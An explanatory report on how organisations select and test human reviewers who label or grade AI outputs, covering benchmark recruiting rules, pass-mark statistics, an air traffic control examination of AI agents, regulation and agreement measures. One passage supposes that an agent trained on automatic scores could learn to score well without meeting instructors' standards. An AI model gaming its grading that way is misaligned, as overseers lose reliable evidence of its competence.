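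The people who write the rating rules should try them out on each other before they test candidates. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) wanted people to rate how native-like chatbots' answers sounded in 47 language varieties. When the researchers rated answers for local tone in five languages they spoke, they could not agree reliably. They rewrote the prompts and guidelines, and the share of paired ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% in the pilot to 84% in the final data for those languages, although it fell in Italian. If they had tested candidates first, they would have failed people for missing answers that they could not agree on themselves.

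### Credentials and recent practice

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, required experts to have at least four years in their occupation and a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. The experts averaged 14 years of experience. *Xpertbench* (2026), a similar benchmark from ByteDance, required three years of practice, and its contributors together held 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. *ProfBench* (2025) generally required consultants to have two years at one of seven named firms or four years at another firm, and scientists to have a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities.

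Such rules establish that somebody trained the candidate and somebody else hired her, but they don't measure how accurately she makes the decision under review. The eleven Glasgow consultants all held the same senior post, yet models trained on their labels often disagreed. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries to build HealthBench, a test of models in medical conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses the judgements of 186 physicians on whether models' answers met particular criteria, and finds disagreement on 22.5% of cases. Some of those cases may have had two defensible answers, but in the others a medical licence didn't show which physician was right.

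Requiring long experience can also exclude good reviewers, because extra years on the claims desk don't teach handlers to recognise forgeries that nobody investigates. It is therefore better to set a low minimum and select reviewers by test, except where the law reserves a judgement for licence holders or candidates need knowledge that no short test could cover.

The insurer should ask separately when the candidate last made this kind of decision, because the number of years in the job doesn't show how recent the experience is. A manager who stopped handling claims five years ago may know a lot about fraud but still apply rules that the insurer has since dropped.

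Some organisations leave candidate checks to vendors. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which drew on 49 experts from 12 industries, vendors ran skill assessments, had recruiters or an AI system conduct interviews, and reviewed candidates' past employers. A vendor's general assessment is unlikely to include this insurer's handwritten receipts, so the insurer would still need to run its own trial.

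### The knowledge test

A knowledge test checks whether candidates understand the rules they will apply. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday moral dilemmas, required candidates to score at least 85 out of 100 in a closed-book theory exam. The experts for *GDPval* took a training course and a quiz. Such tests are cheap, and a computer can mark many of them.

The weakness of these tests is that a candidate can know a rule but not notice when it applies. A handler may define a staged accident perfectly and still miss one in a file. If reviewers will have the guide open as they work, candidates should have it open during the test too. Otherwise, the insurer is partly testing memory.

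### A trial on real cases

A trial is the test most like the job, provided that candidates give the same kind of feedback they would give at work. Candidates to review answers for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, had to rate answers on a five-point scale and rewrite poor ones. On the claims desk, someone who will correct draft notes should correct some in the trial, because choosing well between "refer" and "settle" is little evidence that she can edit well.

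Candidates for *Xpertbench* first sat an examination in their field, then did sample work under the full project's instructions. At least one senior colleague reviewed the sample and accepted it, sent it back for revision or rejected it. The description gives no pass mark, which is reasonable for open-ended work such as writing a professional task, but two seniors may apply different standards. Sending work back also changes what the trial measures, because a candidate who succeeds on her second attempt has shown that she can follow a correction, which is useful, but not that she would have succeeded without it.

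Whitehouse and colleagues gave candidates a practice test in each of four categories and required 80% agreement with the researchers' answers. Those who scored lower repeated the training. The test examples were in English, whatever language the candidates would later judge, so they tested whether candidates understood the guidelines, but not whether they could notice that a Thai sentence was slightly unnatural. To check language ability, the project relied on a 30-minute interview or a supplier's fluency certificate.

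The POLLUX candidates needed relevant education, professional experience and some familiarity with language models. After training, they took an exam for which supervisors had prepared reference scores and comments, and they needed a match of at least 0.7 to pass. Where a candidate's score differed from the reference, the supervisor read the candidate's written comment to judge how serious the difference was. This is a good way to avoid failing someone for a defensible answer, but it misses candidates who reach the right score for a bad reason. The claims desk could also have a supervisor read the reasons behind a few correct answers.

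### Admitting, retraining or rejecting

The pattern of a candidate's mistakes matters more to this decision than the number. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a project on arguments with an unstated premise. People who had passed a screening task labelled a training batch on their own, and an expert checked it for systematic errors before the main work began. If a candidate for the claims desk refers every handwritten receipt, the insurer can show her the investigators' findings and test her again on new claims. If she still refers every one, it should reject her or keep her away from claims with handwritten receipts. Scattered mistakes are harder to fix by retraining because no single belief causes them.

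*ICLE++* (2026), a collection of scored student essays, ranked candidates instead of setting a pass mark. More than 30 undergraduates attended a training session and scored sample essays. *ICLE++* hired the six who came closest to the expected scores, then held another session to discuss their mistakes. Ranking guarantees enough reviewers, but the best six of a weak field may still be weak, and luck will have helped some of them into the top six.

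| Scheme | Minimum background | Test | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Four years in the occupation | Interview, background check, training, quiz | Pass every stage |
| *Xpertbench* | Three years' practice | Examination, then trial | Senior colleague accepts the work |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Language interview or certificate | Practice test in each category | 80%, or retrain |
| Martynov and colleagues | Relevant education and experience | Exam after training | Match of 0.7 |
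| *D2VBench* | Master's degree | Theory paper, then 50 trial items | 85 out of 100, then kappa above 0.75 |
| *ICLE++* | Undergraduate | Sample essays | Among the six closest |

The pass marks are not comparable, because it is easier to be right by luck on some tasks than on others. Someone guessing evenly on a three-point scale, which POLLUX used for most criteria, would match the reference about a third of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

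$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The observed agreement a candidate needs to reach a kappa of 0.75 rises with the agreement expected by chance. With five equally common answers, chance agreement is 20% and the candidate needs 80% observed agreement. With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50% and the candidate needs 87.5%. On the claims desk's live mix, a candidate who referred 10% of claims would agree with the right answers 82% of the time by chance, so she would need 95.5%.

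### How often published work states expertise

Most published studies give less detail than these schemes. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract reporting details from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers covered 2,667 annotation tasks and stated the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of them.

That percentage makes the reporting look better than it is, because it includes 1,061 tasks that needed no specialist knowledge. Of the remaining 1,606 tasks, the papers left out the annotators' expertise for 361, or 22%. They mentioned training of any kind, including practice rounds, for only 18.7% of all tasks. Papers in which people judged a model's outputs gave less detail overall than papers that built a dataset.

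The expertise figures are rough. Two people who independently coded the same tasks agreed on the level of expertise only 52% of the time, partly because papers describe it vaguely. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded preliminary screening only for crowdworkers, so we can't tell from their survey how often experts had to sit a test. The papers often report what kind of annotators they used, but much less often how those annotators were prepared for the task.

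### How long the test should be

Suppose the claims desk gives each candidate 30 gold items and admits anyone who gets at least 24 right. If a candidate has the same chance $p$ of being right on every item, her chance of passing a test of $n$ items with a pass mark of $m$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table applies this to tests of different lengths, all with a pass mark of 80%.

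| Gold items | Pass mark | Right 70% of the time: passes | Right 80%: passes | Right 90%: fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 68% | 7% |
| 30 | 24 | 16% | 61% | 3% |
| 60 | 48 | 6% | 58% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 80 | 2% | 56% | under 0.1% |

A longer test separates weak candidates from strong ones much better. But if the pass mark is 80%, a candidate who is right 80% of the time has about an even chance of passing, however many items she answers. The insurer should therefore set the mark at a level of accuracy where it wouldn't much mind whether a candidate passed or failed.

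The number of weak reviewers admitted also depends on who applies. If 80 of 100 applicants are right 70% of the time and 20 are right 90% of the time, the 30-item test admits about 13 of the weaker group and 19 or 20 of the stronger. Two in five of those admitted would then be from the weaker group. A 60-item test would reduce that to about one in five.

Retakes weaken the test further. If retraining did not improve accuracy, a candidate who is right 70% of the time would have a 29% chance of passing at least one of two 30-item tests, and a 41% chance with three attempts. A scheme that retrains people and tests them again therefore needs new items each time and a limit on attempts, or a longer second test.

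Raising the pass mark keeps out more weak candidates but also fails more good ones. With a mark of 27 out of 30, only 1% of candidates who are right 70% of the time would pass, but 35% of those who are right 90% of the time would fail. *Llama 2* (2023) reports a similarly strict mark in one of Meta's four entry tests for people who would give feedback on the model. Candidates had to agree with the team on more than 26 of 31 questions, so someone with a 90% chance of agreeing on each question would have failed about one time in five. That failure rate may be acceptable when applicants are plentiful, but not when there are only a few senior investigators to choose from.

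A test score is also only an estimate of a candidate's true accuracy. If a candidate gets 24 of 30 items right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. That range includes 70% accuracy, which is equivalent to the 30% error rate at which contractors stop being the cheaper choice.

### Too few positive cases

Thirty claims picked at random from the desk's work would include about three that need investigating. A candidate who settled all 30 without reading them would get about 27 right and pass. The test therefore needs a separate pass mark for sensitivity and enough claims that need investigating to measure it.

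| Positive items | Must catch | Catches 60%: passes | Catches 90%: fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 65% | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 22% | 27% |
| 15 | 12 | 9% | 6% |
| 30 | 24 | 2% | 3% |

No pass mark works well when only three of the test claims need investigating. The desk could instead use 30 claims that need investigating and 30 that don't, and require at least 24 correct answers on each half. A candidate who is right 90% of the time on both kinds would fail about 5% of the time. At six claims an hour, the test takes ten hours, which costs £600 for an investigator or, at £2 a claim, £120 for a contractor. Because including so many claims that need investigating may change how candidates judge, the insurer should compare their scores with their performance in their first weeks on the job.

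The test also needs more hard cases than a random sample would provide. Honest claims with handwritten receipts make up 5% of the desk's work, so a random sample of 30 claims has a 21% chance of including none. If ten of the test's 30 honest items have handwritten receipts, a candidate who wrongly refers nine of them can score at most 21 on that half, and she fails. With only one or two such items, she could have scored 28 or more.

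Investigators and contractors should sit different tests if they will do different work. Contractors who never receive claims with very polished paperwork don't need to recognise forgeries. Investigators do, but the earlier figures are based on the assumption that they would spot only 70% of forgeries. A pass mark of 24 out of 30 on forgeries alone would therefore turn away about five in six investigators, although nobody better is available. The insurer would have to lower the pass mark and train its model on imperfect labels.

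### Who writes the answers

Somebody has to answer the gold items before they can be used to score candidates, and that person's mistakes become part of the standard. Meta scored its 31 questions against its own team's preferences. That made sense because Meta wanted people who would apply its criteria, and the team was in effect the authority on them. The claims desk's questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's preferences. If it scored candidates against its head investigator's answers, it would select people who miss the same things she does.

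Even random mistakes in the reference answers can make a good candidate much more likely to fail. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a candidate who is right 90% of the time will match only 82% of them, according to the earlier formula for random labelling errors. This raises her chance of failing the 30-item test from 3% to 29%.

The best way to avoid this circularity is to test candidates on cases whose outcome somebody has established independently. The desk can take honest claims with handwritten receipts from its closed investigations. It has no ready supply of polished forgeries, but about two thirds of polished claims are forged, so investigating 45 randomly chosen polished claims should produce about 30 confirmed forgeries for the test.

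An outcome-checked claim is still a bad test item if the investigator learned the truth from something outside the file. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark built from clinical cases, requires that each answer match the source case and that a reader could deduce it from the information given. Its rule is to reject any question with a potential flaw. The desk could check whether an outcome can be deduced from the file by asking an investigator who knows the outcome to point to the evidence there.

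Where no outcome exists, a panel has to settle the answer, and its members should answer independently. The cases in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) began as drafts by a language model. One physician approved, edited or rejected each draft, and a second reviewed the remaining drafts without knowing what the first had done. The two physicians rejected 60 of 110 drafts and edited 24 of the 50 they kept. At that rate the desk would need about 132 drafts to get 60 items, though real claims should need less repair than invented ones.

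In *LiveClin*, by contrast, senior physicians inspected the first physicians' assessments, and the two disagreed on only 8.7% of cases. This would be stronger evidence that the answers were sound if the seniors had not seen the earlier assessments. Checking only a sample takes less work. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, a physician other than the author reviewed every case, and senior clinicians then audited about 20% of the cases that remained after screening. On a small test, a 20% audit can easily miss wrong answers. If three of the desk's 60 items had wrong answers, an audit of 12 would miss all three about half the time.

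Panels often drop the items they disagree on. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) had two physicians, with 35 and 41 years of experience, check its cases, and kept a case only if both passed it on every criterion and voted to keep it. If the desk did this with its gold items, fewer candidates would fail over an answer that competent people dispute, but the test would be easier. Suppose the panel agrees on 70% of claims, and a candidate gets 95% of those right but only 65% of the rest. She would score about 95% on the test and 86% on live work. Dropping disputed items also leaves in any mistakes that the whole panel shares, and candidates who know better lose marks for them.

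The desk could keep the split claims in an unscored part of the test and read candidates' reasons for their answers. A candidate who sees why a claim is hard may be more useful than one who happens to side with the majority.

Another method is to admit people who agree with one another, which requires no reference answers. *POLAR* (2025), a collection of polarised online posts in many languages, used pilot rounds and kept only crowdworkers who reached a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, of at least 0.8. This removes careless workers and people who have misread the instructions. But on the claims desk, it would admit a group of handlers who all distrust handwritten receipts and exclude the one who doesn't.

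### Measuring consistency when nobody knows the answer

In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to assess experts without reference answers or comparisons with colleagues. They argued that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and judge the same case the same way each time. Both abilities are needed, because someone who rates every claim 5 out of 10 is perfectly consistent, and someone who picks numbers at random gives different claims different ratings.

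Their index divides discrimination by inconsistency. They named it CWS after themselves and the statistician William Cochran, who had used a similar ratio in 1943 to compare scales of measurement. If a candidate rates $n$ cases $r$ times each, then

$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\dfrac{r}{n-1}\displaystyle\sum_i (M_i - M)^2}{\dfrac{1}{n(r-1)}\displaystyle\sum_i\sum_j (x_{ij} - M_i)^2}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is her $j$-th rating of case $i$, $M_i$ is her average for that case and $M$ is her average over all cases. The top measures how far apart she places different cases, and the bottom how much her ratings of the same case vary. With enough ratings, guessing gives a value near 1.

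In the next table, three invented candidates each rate four claims from 0 to 10 for how suspicious they look, then rate them again a month later.

| Claim | Investigator | Handler | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, handwritten receipt | 3, 5 | 8, 9 | 3, 7 |
| Honest, nothing unusual | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Fraudulent, several recent claims | 7, 9 | 8, 9 | 4, 8 |
| Fraudulent, polished forgery | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 7, 3 |
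| CWS | 7.6 | 65 | 0.2 |

The index identifies the guesser but ranks the handler far above the investigator. Yet the handler is wrong about two of the four claims, while the investigator rates both frauds above both honest claims. Like the learnability check on the Glasgow consultants, the index rewards consistent use of a bad rule. Weiss and Shanteau accepted this limit and presented discrimination and consistency as necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

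The claims desk could therefore reject someone for a low value, because a person who contradicts herself cannot be following a stable standard, right or wrong. It should not admit anyone on a high value alone. A usable test would need dozens of claims, with enough time between ratings of the same claim that candidates don't remember their earlier answers. All candidates would also have to rate the same claims, since a set of obvious frauds and ordinary claims would raise everybody's score.

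## Professional licences and legal rules on who may judge

An organisation that qualifies its own reviewers has to write the standard, build the test and find someone qualified to mark it. In some professions, such as air traffic control, regulators and training colleges have already done this for human entrants. Researchers have put AI systems through part of the air traffic control training course, with the course's own instructors as examiners.

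### The course for new controllers

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five-month Basic course that NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, gives new trainees. Students take classroom lessons and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises, set in a fictional block of airspace called Medway, while another person plays the pilots. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling (getting aircraft where they need to go), planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, radio communication, and "human factors" such as resilience after a mistake.

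UK law sets the training objectives that NATS must teach. The Civil Aviation Authority groups them and adds detail, and NATS keeps an index of how it teaches and tests each one. The researchers used the 39 objectives that instructors assess through practical exercises, such as "Identify separation problems". They left out subjects like aviation law, for which students sit written and oral exams.

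The researchers then held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide what to expect of an AI agent, here a program that gives instructions to simulated aircraft. They wanted to drop only the parts of the course that would complicate the engineering without testing the core task of keeping aircraft apart. The resulting list has 64 specific behaviours. Agents are exempt from 22 of these, and three more count only in part.

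Communication is the largest omission. An agent sends commands straight to the simulator, so the exercises don't test whether it would notice a pilot reading back the wrong altitude. They also exclude human factors and fix the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so an agent has to keep to those agreements but not negotiate them. An agent that passed would have completed a reduced version of a beginners' course and would still be far from qualifying for a licence.

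### The examination

Developers can run their agents on the 30 or so training exercises as often as they like. The researchers hold back three half-hour exercises for the examination, just as the college hides them from students. An instructor who knows the exemptions watches each run and writes a report, grading each area as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and marks each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be marked satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, so the assessor can overlook an isolated slip but fail a candidate for repeating the same error. An overall percentage would not distinguish between those two cases.

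The method works only if different instructors give similar grades. To test this, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each one independently. The average Spearman's rho, which compares how two instructors rank the runs, was 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all the instructors, was 0.64. Both equal 1 when everyone produces the same ranking. When the researchers shuffled each instructor's scores at random, agreement fell far below these values. Instructors were about as consistent on agents as on trainees, so the unfamiliar style of a machine did not seem to confuse them.

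However, beating shuffled scores is a weak test, and at 0.59 two instructors can still differ considerably over the same run. The experiment also tested only the instructors' grades, not whether a second assessor given the same three reports would reach the same verdict.

The grades also depend on the simulator. If an aircraft climbs faster in the researchers' simulator than in the college's, a conflict built into the exercise may disappear. The researchers therefore fed the instructions from 46 trainee sessions into their own simulator and compared the flight paths. In each exercise, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally of the college's version. Instructors thought differences within those limits were unlikely to change the conflicts. The researchers checked the remaining aircraft by hand.

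### How the two agents did

Both agents were prototypes from Project Bluebird, the research programme behind the framework. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and studying training materials. Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to search for efficient routes that meet set constraints.

In the table, a pass means that the assessor marked the agent satisfactory in that area.

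| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed, and the safety results show why the researchers wanted professional examiners. Controllers on the course must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Neither agent broke that rule in the runs the assessors described, so a program that only counted breaches would have given them full marks. But the course teaches students to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no further instructions, the pilot responded slowly or the weather changed. Falcon repeatedly failed to do this. Hawk's assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure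 separation.

The developers also learned from the written reports what to fix. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft left the sector at the wrong level, and its plans seemed short-term. The developers changed Hawk's rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and the August reports recorded improvements on both points.

It is uncertain how far that improvement would carry over to new traffic. Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so Hawk seems to have been tested on the same ones twice, the second time after its developers had read a detailed criticism of the first attempt. The FDA discourages reusing test cases for software that marks medical images, and it encourages manufacturers to use newly acquired cases if they have retrained the algorithm since the last test.

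### Why these grades are not training data

Carvell and colleagues used the instructors to assess agents. The three examinations produced nine reports, each with grades in four areas, for a total of 36 grades. The developers read the reports and changed Hawk by hand. They did not train a model on the grades, and 36 would be far too few to train a reward model.

The researchers plan to turn expert feedback into numerical objectives and reward functions that an agent could learn from, but the obstacle is the instructors' time. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning needs many thousands of hours of simulated traffic, and that the researchers' simulator can run up to 200 times faster than real time. At that speed, it generates 1,000 hours of traffic in five hours. An instructor would need about half a year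 of full-time work to watch that traffic at normal speed.

Nearly all the grading during training would therefore have to be automatic, with instructors checking a sample. Pepper and colleagues argue that automated methods alone can't capture the judgements controllers make in a particular situation. If they are right, an agent trained on automatic scores could learn to score well without meeting an instructor's standards, and instructors would have to check a large enough sample to detect this.

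### What the FDA asks about clinicians

In August 2026 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, raised the possibility of examining AI in a similar way. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, neither sets nor proposes policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the paper's central idea as an approach modelled on medical training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. A device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety. Its developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by having clinicians judge its answers or by running it in the background during real care.

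Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, thinks this is essentially the testing that manufacturers already do under other names. She also notes that the paper does not discuss how manufacturers should determine the requirements for a generative device. NATS could take most of its requirements from an existing course, but a company that makes a general medical chatbot has no equivalent source.

The FDA's expectations currently concern the people who produce the data. Its guidance on image-marking software is final. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) extends similar questions to AI-enabled devices in general, but it is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Even final guidance contains only recommendations,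 so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

The draft treats setting the reference standard and annotating data as separate jobs. Where clinicians set the standard, the manufacturer should report much the same facts as for image-marking software, including how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, and how it settled their disagreements. It should also report whether it withheld certain information from them, such as each other's answers, how much their readings differed from each other's or from their own earlier ones, and whether that much variation is normal for the measurement.

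The manufacturer should describe the annotators' expertise, training and instructions, and its plan for dealing with wrong labels. The FDA recommends that each annotator work independently, without knowing the others' decisions. The FDA's list does not set a minimum number of clinicians or name a specialty, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice of clinicians for the task.

The clinicians who try out a device in a study need a different kind of qualification. The FDA wants these readers to represent the people who will use the device, and warns that a small group from one clinic may not. A manufacturer that recruited only eminent specialists as readers could misjudge how well the device works for typical users, although those specialists might be the right people to set the correct answers.

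Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises device filings, reports that the manufacturer of one cleared dental device tested it on 1,147 X-ray images from clinical sites across the United States. Three endodontists, dentists who specialise in the inside of the tooth and the tissue around its root, set the reference standard by consensus. Their specialty fits the task, but the filing does not give their years of experience. It is also unclear from the word "consensus" whether they read the images separately before comparing answers. If they discussed each image from the start, the most senior or confident of them could have decided many of the answers.

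Some filings give much less detail about the reviewers. Innolitics found that the filing for a device tested on 388 CT scans described the people who provided the correct answers only as "experienced radiologists", without giving their number or specific qualifications, though it recorded that the scans came from 296 imaging facilities in 48 states. These filings are public documents, and a manufacturer may have told the FDA more in confidence.

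### Competence to oversee a system in the EU

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. This rule applies to people who supervise a system in use. Authority here means the power to overrule the system, not to define the right answer.

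Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The "necessary" competence depends on the system and its use. The Act does not prescribe an examination, a licence or a number of years in the job.

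None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the National Law Review, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028.

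Article 10, which covers training data, requires a provider of a high-risk system to manage how it labels data, examine the data for bias, and use data that is relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider's technical documentation must also describe the labelling procedures where relevant. But Article 10 sets no qualifications for the people who label the data. A provider could in principle use contractors with no professional background if it could show that their labels were good enough, while a hospital using the finished system would still need competent staff to oversee it.

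The invented insurer would probably fall outside both sets of duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not deciding which stolen-bicycle claims to investigate. A company that had to appoint competent overseers would still have to check their overrides, like any other logged decisions, before using them as training labels.

### China's rules for annotators

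China regulates the labelling work directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 8, providers that use manual labelling during development must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels, check a sample for accuracy, and give their annotators the necessary training. The Measures would not normally cover a model that an insurer built only for its own staff.

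In February 2024 China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published a technical document, TC260-003, that sets out a procedure for meeting these general duties. The provider must train its annotators in the labelling rules, the software, quality checks and data security, then examine them and allow only those who pass to work. It must also retrain and re-examine them periodically, suspend or withdraw a person's qualification when necessary, and allow enough time for each labelling task.

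TC260-003 bars the same person from both labelling and checking on one task. A checker inspects a sample from each batch of labels meant to make a model more useful, but at least one checker has to approve every item when the labels are meant to make the model safer.

A national standard on annotation security, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It also covers the training and examination of annotators and the separation of labelling from checking. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so unlike the Measures, it does not bind companies. But many providers must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they launch a public service, which gives them a strong reason to follow official standards.

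These rules specify the process in more detail than the EU Act does, but they have little to do with specialist knowledge. The examination in TC260-003 tests whether annotators understand the labelling rules and know how to use the software, recognise security risks and protect data. Many of the security risks concern content that Chinese law prohibits. An annotator could pass without being able to read a medical scan, even though the labelling rules are supposed to reflect the characteristics of each field.

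Separating labelling from checking helps most with random mistakes. Suppose two contractors on the claims desk each get 20% of claims wrong at random and judge every claim independently. They would give the same wrong answer on only 4% of claims, and the desk could send their disagreements to someone else. But both contractors would mistake forgeries with very polished paperwork for honest claims. The checker would approve every one of those mistakes, and the records would show that two qualified people had agreed.

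### What a licence shows about a reviewer

A licence shows that its holder met a standard on some date and may lawfully do a certain kind of work. A regulator can also take it away, so the holder has something to lose. Both facts are useful to an organisation that cannot assess a surgeon or a controller itself.

How much a licence shows about its holder's competence depends on how narrow it is and how often the holder has to renew it. An American medical licence is general, so a psychiatrist who hasn't read a scan since medical school may lawfully interpret a chest scan. Specialist certification, which is separate, is better evidence that a doctor can do so well. A UK air traffic controller's licence carries endorsements for particular places of work, which lapse unless the controller keeps working there and passes regular assessments. A current endorsement is therefore good evidence of recent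 practice at that location.

No licence shows how often its holder gets the decision under review wrong, and people with the same qualification can disagree, as the Glasgow consultants did. The NATS instructors shared a college and a written set of competencies but still fell well short of full agreement. An organisation that recruits licence holders has to measure how accurate they are and how much they disagree, as it would for anyone else.

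Being licensed to do a job is different from being qualified to judge others doing it. Under air traffic control law, for example, controllers need a separate endorsement to assess others. To get it, they must normally have at least two years' licensed experience and complete an assessor course, and they must renew it every three years. Most employers who need reviewers recruit practitioners and overlook the profession's examiners, who have practice in applying a common standard to other people's work and explaining their grades. A hospital could start with the consultants who already assess its trainees. It would still have to test them on the model's outputs, because a model may write a fluent, confident note containing a mistake that no trainee would make.

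## Telling reviewer error from professional disagreement

Two reviewers with the right licences and good test scores will still answer some cases differently. One may have clicked the wrong button, or they may disagree about the right answer. Retraining can fix careless habits, but retraining someone over a difference of professional opinion only replaces her view with somebody else's. An organisation therefore has to measure how often its reviewers disagree and find out why.

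### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers on the invented claims desk judge the same 1,000 claims.

| | Second reviewer refers | Second reviewer settles |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer refers | 80 | 25 |
| First reviewer settles | 25 | 870 |

They agree on 950 claims, or 95%. But each refers 10.5% of claims, so by chance they would both refer a claim 1.1% of the time (0.105²) and both settle it 80.1% of the time (0.895²), which makes chance agreement 81.2%. Correcting for that, as in the entry tests, gives Cohen's kappa:

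$$\kappa = \frac{0.95 - 0.812}{1 - 0.812} \approx 0.73$$

The overlap measure used in legal document review is even lower. Both reviewers referred 80 (62%) of the 130 claims that at least one of them referred.

Kappa also depends on how common positive cases are. The next table is for two reviewers, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, whose mistakes are independent.

| Claims that need investigating | Raw agreement | Kappa |
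|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.13 |

When few claims need investigating, most referrals are false alarms, and the two reviewers' false alarms fall on different claims. If the desk measured kappa on a test set where half the claims needed investigating, and later on live claims, it might see kappa fall and wrongly conclude that its reviewers had got worse.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language data, describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one answer dominates. For the 1,000 claims above, AC1 is about 0.94. Since the choice of statistic can move the result from 0.73 to 0.94, the desk should also report the four counts so that anyone can calculate either statistic. James also warns that not everyone accepts the conventional verbal labels, such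 as "substantial" for a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8, and recommends reporting confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the 0.73 result runs from about 0.66 to 0.81, and would be about three times as wide with 100 claims.

### Scores and larger groups

For scores, such as marks out of ten, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the cases, rather than from the reviewers or chance. If an investigator scores four claims 2, 4, 6 and 8 for suspicion and a handler scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10, a version that measures consistency gives 1, because the handler is always two points higher. A version that requires the scores to match gives 0.77, and the handler's general severity accounts for the whole difference. Some versions estimate the reliability of a single reviewer's score and others that of a panel's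 average, which is normally higher, so a report should state which version it used.

The intraclass correlation has a weakness similar to kappa's. If the cases are all nearly equal in quality, even small differences between reviewers will produce a low figure.

Krippendorff's alpha divides the disagreement observed on the same cases by the disagreement expected if all the answers were shuffled among the cases, and subtracts the result from 1. It works with any number of reviewers and with missing answers, so it is convenient for a desk that sends each claim to three of its ten reviewers. It can also count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. For the two reviewers above, alpha is also about 0.73.

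Alpha is negative when reviewers' answers on the same case differ more, on average, than answers drawn at random from the whole set. This can happen even if the reviewers don't rank the cases in opposite orders. If one handler scored every claim 4 and another scored every claim 2, they would always differ by two points, but two scores drawn at random from the whole set would match about half the time, so alpha would be close to −1.

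### Leniency, particular cases and day-to-day variation

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) divides unwanted variation in professional judgement into three parts. Level noise is a difference in general leniency, such as the handler's two extra points. Pattern noise is a person's own reaction to particular cases. For example, two reviewers may refer the same number of claims, but one is harder on handwritten receipts and the other on late claims. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who might refer a claim on Monday and settle the same claim on Friday.

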